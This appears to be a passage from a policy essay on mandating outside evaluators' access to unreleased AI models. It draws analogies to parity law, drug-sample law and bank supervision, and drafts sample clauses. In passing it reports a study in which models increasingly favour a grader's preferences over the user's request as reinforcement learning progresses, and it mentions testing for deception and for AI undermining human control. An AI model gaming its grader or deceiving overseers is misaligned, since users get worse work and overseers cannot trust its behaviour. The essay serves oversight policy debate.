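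The FDA already knows a drug's dangers when a manufacturer applies, because it approved both the drug and its safety program. No AI regulator has this advantage, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation sees unreleased models only when developers volunteer them. The FDA can also take up to 120 days over an authorization, after which the company has 31 days to deliver. A five-month wait matters little for a drug that will not change, but on that timetable an evaluator who had applied to test Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 would still have been waiting when the November one existed.

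The CREATES Act's penalty would not fit unreleased models either. The act covers only FDA-approved drugs, and it caps the award at what the drug earned during the delay. A model that only employees use may earn nothing directly, even if it is valuable to the company, so the same formula could cap the award at zero. A mandate would have to base the penalty on something else, such as the developer's total revenue, as the DSA does.

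## Whether the precedent carries over to AI

The platform and drug-sample laws resemble outside testing of AI models more closely than parity law does, but neither promises outsiders the same treatment as insiders. An equal-access mandate would, and parity law has the longer record of what companies do with a promise of equal treatment. The case for treating that record as a warning has five premises:

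1. An equality rule binds firmly only on terms that people can count or compare directly.
2. The regulated company writes and applies all the other terms.
3. The company gains by restricting.
4. Outsiders cannot see how the company treats the two groups.
5. An equal-access mandate for AI would share these features.

If all five premises are true, restrictions on outside researchers would survive an equal-access mandate or reappear in its scope, gatekeeping and review criteria. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

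### Does equality bind only what people can count?

The comparability test for limits such as prior authorization has sometimes worked. Dozens of health plans dropped restrictions after a regulator asked them for a justification, and United gave up its ALERT reviews of psychotherapy. Comparison should be easier in AI than in medicine, because an employee and an outside evaluator can request the same thing, while depression and a knee injury need different treatments.

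That comparison shows whether two people got the same permission, but not whether a refusal mattered, and there is little agreement on that in AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could verify. If experts disagree about what a test for deception requires, a developer can always argue that the evaluator did not need the model's activations.

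The lack of standards is also a reason to want an equality rule, because a rule that promises "adequate" access needs someone to define "adequate". An equality rule can rely on the developer's own decisions about what its safety staff need, which are probably better informed than a legislator's. The premise is too strong, because an equality rule can bind even on terms that nobody can count. But parity law suggests that it does so slowly, and mostly where the difference in treatment is large.

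### Who writes the other terms?

Lawmakers can take control of the other terms away from the company. California did this with medical-necessity criteria, and the CREATES Act did it with the decision on whether a drug study is safe.

Evaluators can also negotiate terms, which individual patients cannot. A patient usually joins whatever plan an employer offers and may learn about its review criteria only after being refused coverage. Evaluators are experts who deal with the same few companies repeatedly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organization's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

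Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for their next project, whereas a patient who wins an appeal doesn't need to please the insurer's reviewers. METR works with several developers and could survive losing one, but an organization with a single partner has much less freedom to displease it.

Without a law, developers set the terms of third-party assessments. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the industry body's members, in which developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results and give them only the minimum information necessary. Both are sensible ways to run a test, but the developer decides which results are meaningful and what information is necessary.

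A legislature would also have no ready-made criteria to adopt, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation does not yet have standards for access or reporting. Developers will therefore write the terms at first, even if the law is meant to prevent this, unless lawmakers also fund an institution that can write them instead.

### Do developers gain by restricting?

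This premise fits AI less well than insurance. An insurer seldom makes money from another claim for psychotherapy, but a developer can benefit from giving outside evaluators access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can confirm a company's own results, find problems its methods missed, and supply expertise it lacks, for example in biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues add that customers and investors may commit more readily to a system that independent auditors have examined. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

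Developers have also allowed unwelcome findings to be published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. OpenAI has worked with Apollo Research on a study showing that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over the user's request as reinforcement learning progresses.

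A developer's expected gain from an evaluation depends on how likely it thinks a damaging report is. Suppose a clean report would bring in $50 million in extra sales, and a damaging one would cost $500 million by delaying a launch. If the developer thinks the chance of a damaging report is 5 percent, it can expect to gain $22.5 million on average by inviting evaluators. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, it can expect to lose $60 million. The break-even point is about 9 percent.

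A developer that considered only these sums would invite evaluators to test the models it was confident about and keep them away from the ones it doubted, and it would know better than any outsider which were which. Published evaluations would then look reassuring partly because the developer had chosen which models were tested.

Actual developers have other reasons to want bad news early, including the losses they would face from a disaster that an evaluator could have prevented. Refusing access would also hurt them more if the public heard about it, because customers could suspect a problem. Insurers often gain from restricting access, but developers generally don't. They may gain from it when a finding is likely to hurt them, which is when outside access would be most useful.

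### Can outsiders see the comparison?

The small number of frontier developers is a large advantage for a regulator. EBSA oversees about 2.6 million health plans (US Department of Labor, 2026) and has one investigator for every 7,700 plans, or roughly 340 investigators. A tenth as many investigators would be enough to place five or six at each of six frontier developers, where they could watch how the company handled requests instead of reading its description.

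An insurance regulator can spot an unusual restriction by comparing hundreds of plans, but an AI regulator with only six developers to compare may find no normal practice among them.

Giving a few outsiders access also does not let everyone else see what they saw. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It may be doing so for METR's six-person team, but METR's readers still know much less than the team does. METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations. Readers who cannot see that evidence cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

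In late November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on December 4, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would keep the material confidential, so the reasons for not publishing it did not justify withholding it from the committee. Byrne asked for a copy by December 11.

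Even evaluators inside a company have to trust it to some extent. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, and at the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. For AI, the premise should therefore be that a few outsiders may see much of the comparison but cannot fully verify it or show it to anyone else.

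### Are employees and outsiders alike?

Parity law compares two groups of patients who belong to the same plan and pay the same premiums. Employees and outside researchers are less alike. An employee works for one company, often owns shares in it and can lose their job there, while an outside researcher may be working at a competitor next month. The developer therefore has fair reasons to treat them differently, and it doesn't give all its employees the same treatment either. Hurel and colleagues list "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their task requires, among the established principles of security.

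Equal permissions alone would not produce equal results. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said, according to EconoTimes.

These differences justify different terms only where the terms address them. An evaluator might carry secrets to a competitor, which is a good reason to require a confidentiality agreement or a waiting period between projects. That risk does little to justify withholding a model's activations from someone who has signed the agreement and works on the developer's own computer. A regulator could ask whether the company would refuse an employee with the same task, equipment and supervision. If it would not, the company should have to explain why the request is more dangerous when it comes from an outsider.

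Misuse and theft are a harder problem with no equivalent in parity law, because unnecessary therapy wastes money but endangers nobody. METR's two security incidents in 2026 did little damage, but they showed that attackers target evaluators. Some restrictions should therefore remain under an equal-access mandate, and their presence would not prove that the mandate had failed.

Security also gives a developer a better excuse than insurers had. United did not want patients to know that its finance department had influenced its guidelines, but a developer can advertise that it has tightened security. It takes technical staff to judge whether the change is a necessary precaution or just a convenient one.

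The government may also restrict access itself, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. Parity law offers little guidance in such cases, because in most parity disputes the government is trying to loosen a private company's restrictions.

The objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Developers have more reasons than insurers to grant access, and they would be easier for regulators to monitor. But developers would still write most of the terms, and they could defend a restriction on grounds that outsiders cannot easily check. The argument also gives more reason to expect old restrictions to survive than to expect new ones to appear. The clearest evidence that health plans replaced one limit with another comes from the 1996 act, which left an obvious substitute legal. Developers may not need a substitute, because many of their current restrictions already depend on whom they choose to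 admit and on case-by-case judgment.

### What a year's delay costs

EBSA's decisions on final determinations took 13 months on average. A delay like that can do lasting harm to a patient, but the disputed treatment will probably still exist and be useful afterward. Over the same period, an AI model may have been replaced several times.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models change in the meantime. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the growth over a delay is:

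growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

Twelve months is about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase. The table applies the formula to some other waiting times.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | The EU Code's example of 20 business days for an evaluation | 1.2 times |
| 5 months | The longest FDA authorization plus delivery under the CREATES Act | 2.6 times |
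| 13 months | EBSA's average decision on a final determination | 12 times |
| 24 months | The European Commission's proceedings against X, up to the fine | 100 times |

A developer might refuse an evaluator access to a model that can handle eight-hour tasks. If a regulator overturns the refusal a year later, the best models may by then handle 80-hour tasks (two working weeks), and the developer will probably have stopped using the model that the evaluator is now allowed to study.

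METR's tasks are largely about software, and progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer, so the tenfold figure does not mean that models become ten times as dangerous or as good at everything in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. An old safety test could therefore remain informative about some abilities for longer than the formula suggests, but it could also become outdated sooner if a model suddenly gained a dangerous skill.

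The estimate of the growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so time horizons would grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected every model equally would not change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Past data also cannot show that the trend will last another year.

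Delay also does less harm when the dispute concerns a policy. If a developer never lets outsiders fine-tune its models, a ruling against that policy would help with every later model, even if the ruling took a year. A regulator could therefore use full investigations for general policies and a much faster procedure for individual requests. It could also let evaluators keep low-risk access, such as sending a model questions, during a dispute. A developer would then have less to gain from prolonging the dispute.

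### Bank examiners as a rival precedent

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. Bank supervision has an advantage over parity law as a precedent because an examiner's right to inspect records does not depend on what anyone else can see. The bank cannot reduce that right by restricting its own staff, and nobody has to decide which employee's access is the right benchmark.

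The comparison is weakest on authority. Bank examiners work for public agencies with legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

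Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has since published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and it does not depend on the company for money. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. The point about authority is still valid, because Anthropic can withdraw access and no donor can replace it. A legal mandate could remove that weakness.

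Bank supervision would provide only part of what an equal-access mandate is meant to provide. It gives access to official examiners, so it would not help a university laboratory with an unusual idea. Examiners also keep most of what they learn about a bank confidential, while outside evaluators want to publish. If AI examiners followed the banking model closely, regulators might learn much more about frontier models while the public learned very little.

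Brundage and colleagues draw on examples from the private sector, where companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, and security specialists hired to break into their systems. These examples show that outsiders can handle sensitive information under strict terms. But the company often chooses the outsider, so Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that would prevent developers from choosing auditors who will go easy on them, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

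### A sample clause and its amendments

A legislator might write a simple mandate such as "Outside safety researchers shall have the same access as employees." A developer could appear to comply while using any of scope, gatekeeping or review criteria to keep outsiders away from its best model.

#### Scope

The developer moves its newest model, and the 40 people who use it, into a separate research company that it owns. Those people are no longer the developer's employees. Its remaining employees cannot use the model, so outsiders have no right to use it either. Parity law faced the same problem with employers that might split in two to qualify as small, and its solution could be copied here:

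> "Employees" includes everyone who works for the developer, its contractors or any company under common ownership.

This would require a conglomerate to track model use in businesses that have nothing to do with AI research. It could also discourage useful sharing. If a developer gave a chip designer early access to a model for one narrow project, outside researchers could claim the same access, so the developer might decide not to share the model.

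#### Gatekeeping

The developer requires everyone with access to pass the same eight-week background check. The rule makes no distinction between employees and outsiders. But for an employee who stays three years, eight weeks is about 5 percent of the time in the job. For an evaluator with a six-week project, the check takes longer than the work. An amendment could set a deadline and let evaluators reuse a check they have already passed:

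> The developer shall decide each application within 15 working days and shall accept a current security clearance from any other covered developer.

A faster check is more likely to miss a spy, and a shared clearance would let one company's mistake expose all the others. Fifteen working days would still be half of a six-week project, though an evaluator with a current clearance would not have to wait.

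#### Review criteria

The developer gives everyone only the access that their task requires. This is ordinary security practice, and OpenAI describes the access of its embedded assessors in similar terms, as "based on what each evaluation needs", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The developer then decides that its own testers need to fine-tune the model, but that an outsider studying the same risk can manage by asking it questions. The amendment would restrict that judgment and give the final decision to someone else:

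> The developer may substitute lesser access only if it shows that the substitute is about as likely to reveal the problem under study. An independent panel shall settle disputes within ten working days.

The panel would need experts who are already scarce, and those experts would learn secrets from every developer. The panel could also approve an experiment that turned out to be dangerous.

#### Redacted evidence

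Evaluators with excellent access may still be unable to show the public why they reached their conclusions. Byrne's request to Anthropic suggests a compromise, which is close to a proposal by Brundage and colleagues to share full audit reports with regulators in some cases:

> The developer shall give the regulator, in confidence, any evidence that it removes from a published report.

Every additional reader of confidential evidence increases the chance of a leak. Officials who acted on that evidence would also struggle to explain their decisions to people who could not see it.

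These amendments lengthen the clause from ten words to about a hundred, and some of the added words are easy to dispute. Lawyers could argue for months over whether questioning a model is "about as likely" to reveal deception as fine-tuning it. Lawmakers could instead keep the ten words and let a regulator supply the details and revise them as models change. But a later government could suspend those details without repealing the law, as the Trump administration did with much of the 2024 parity rule.
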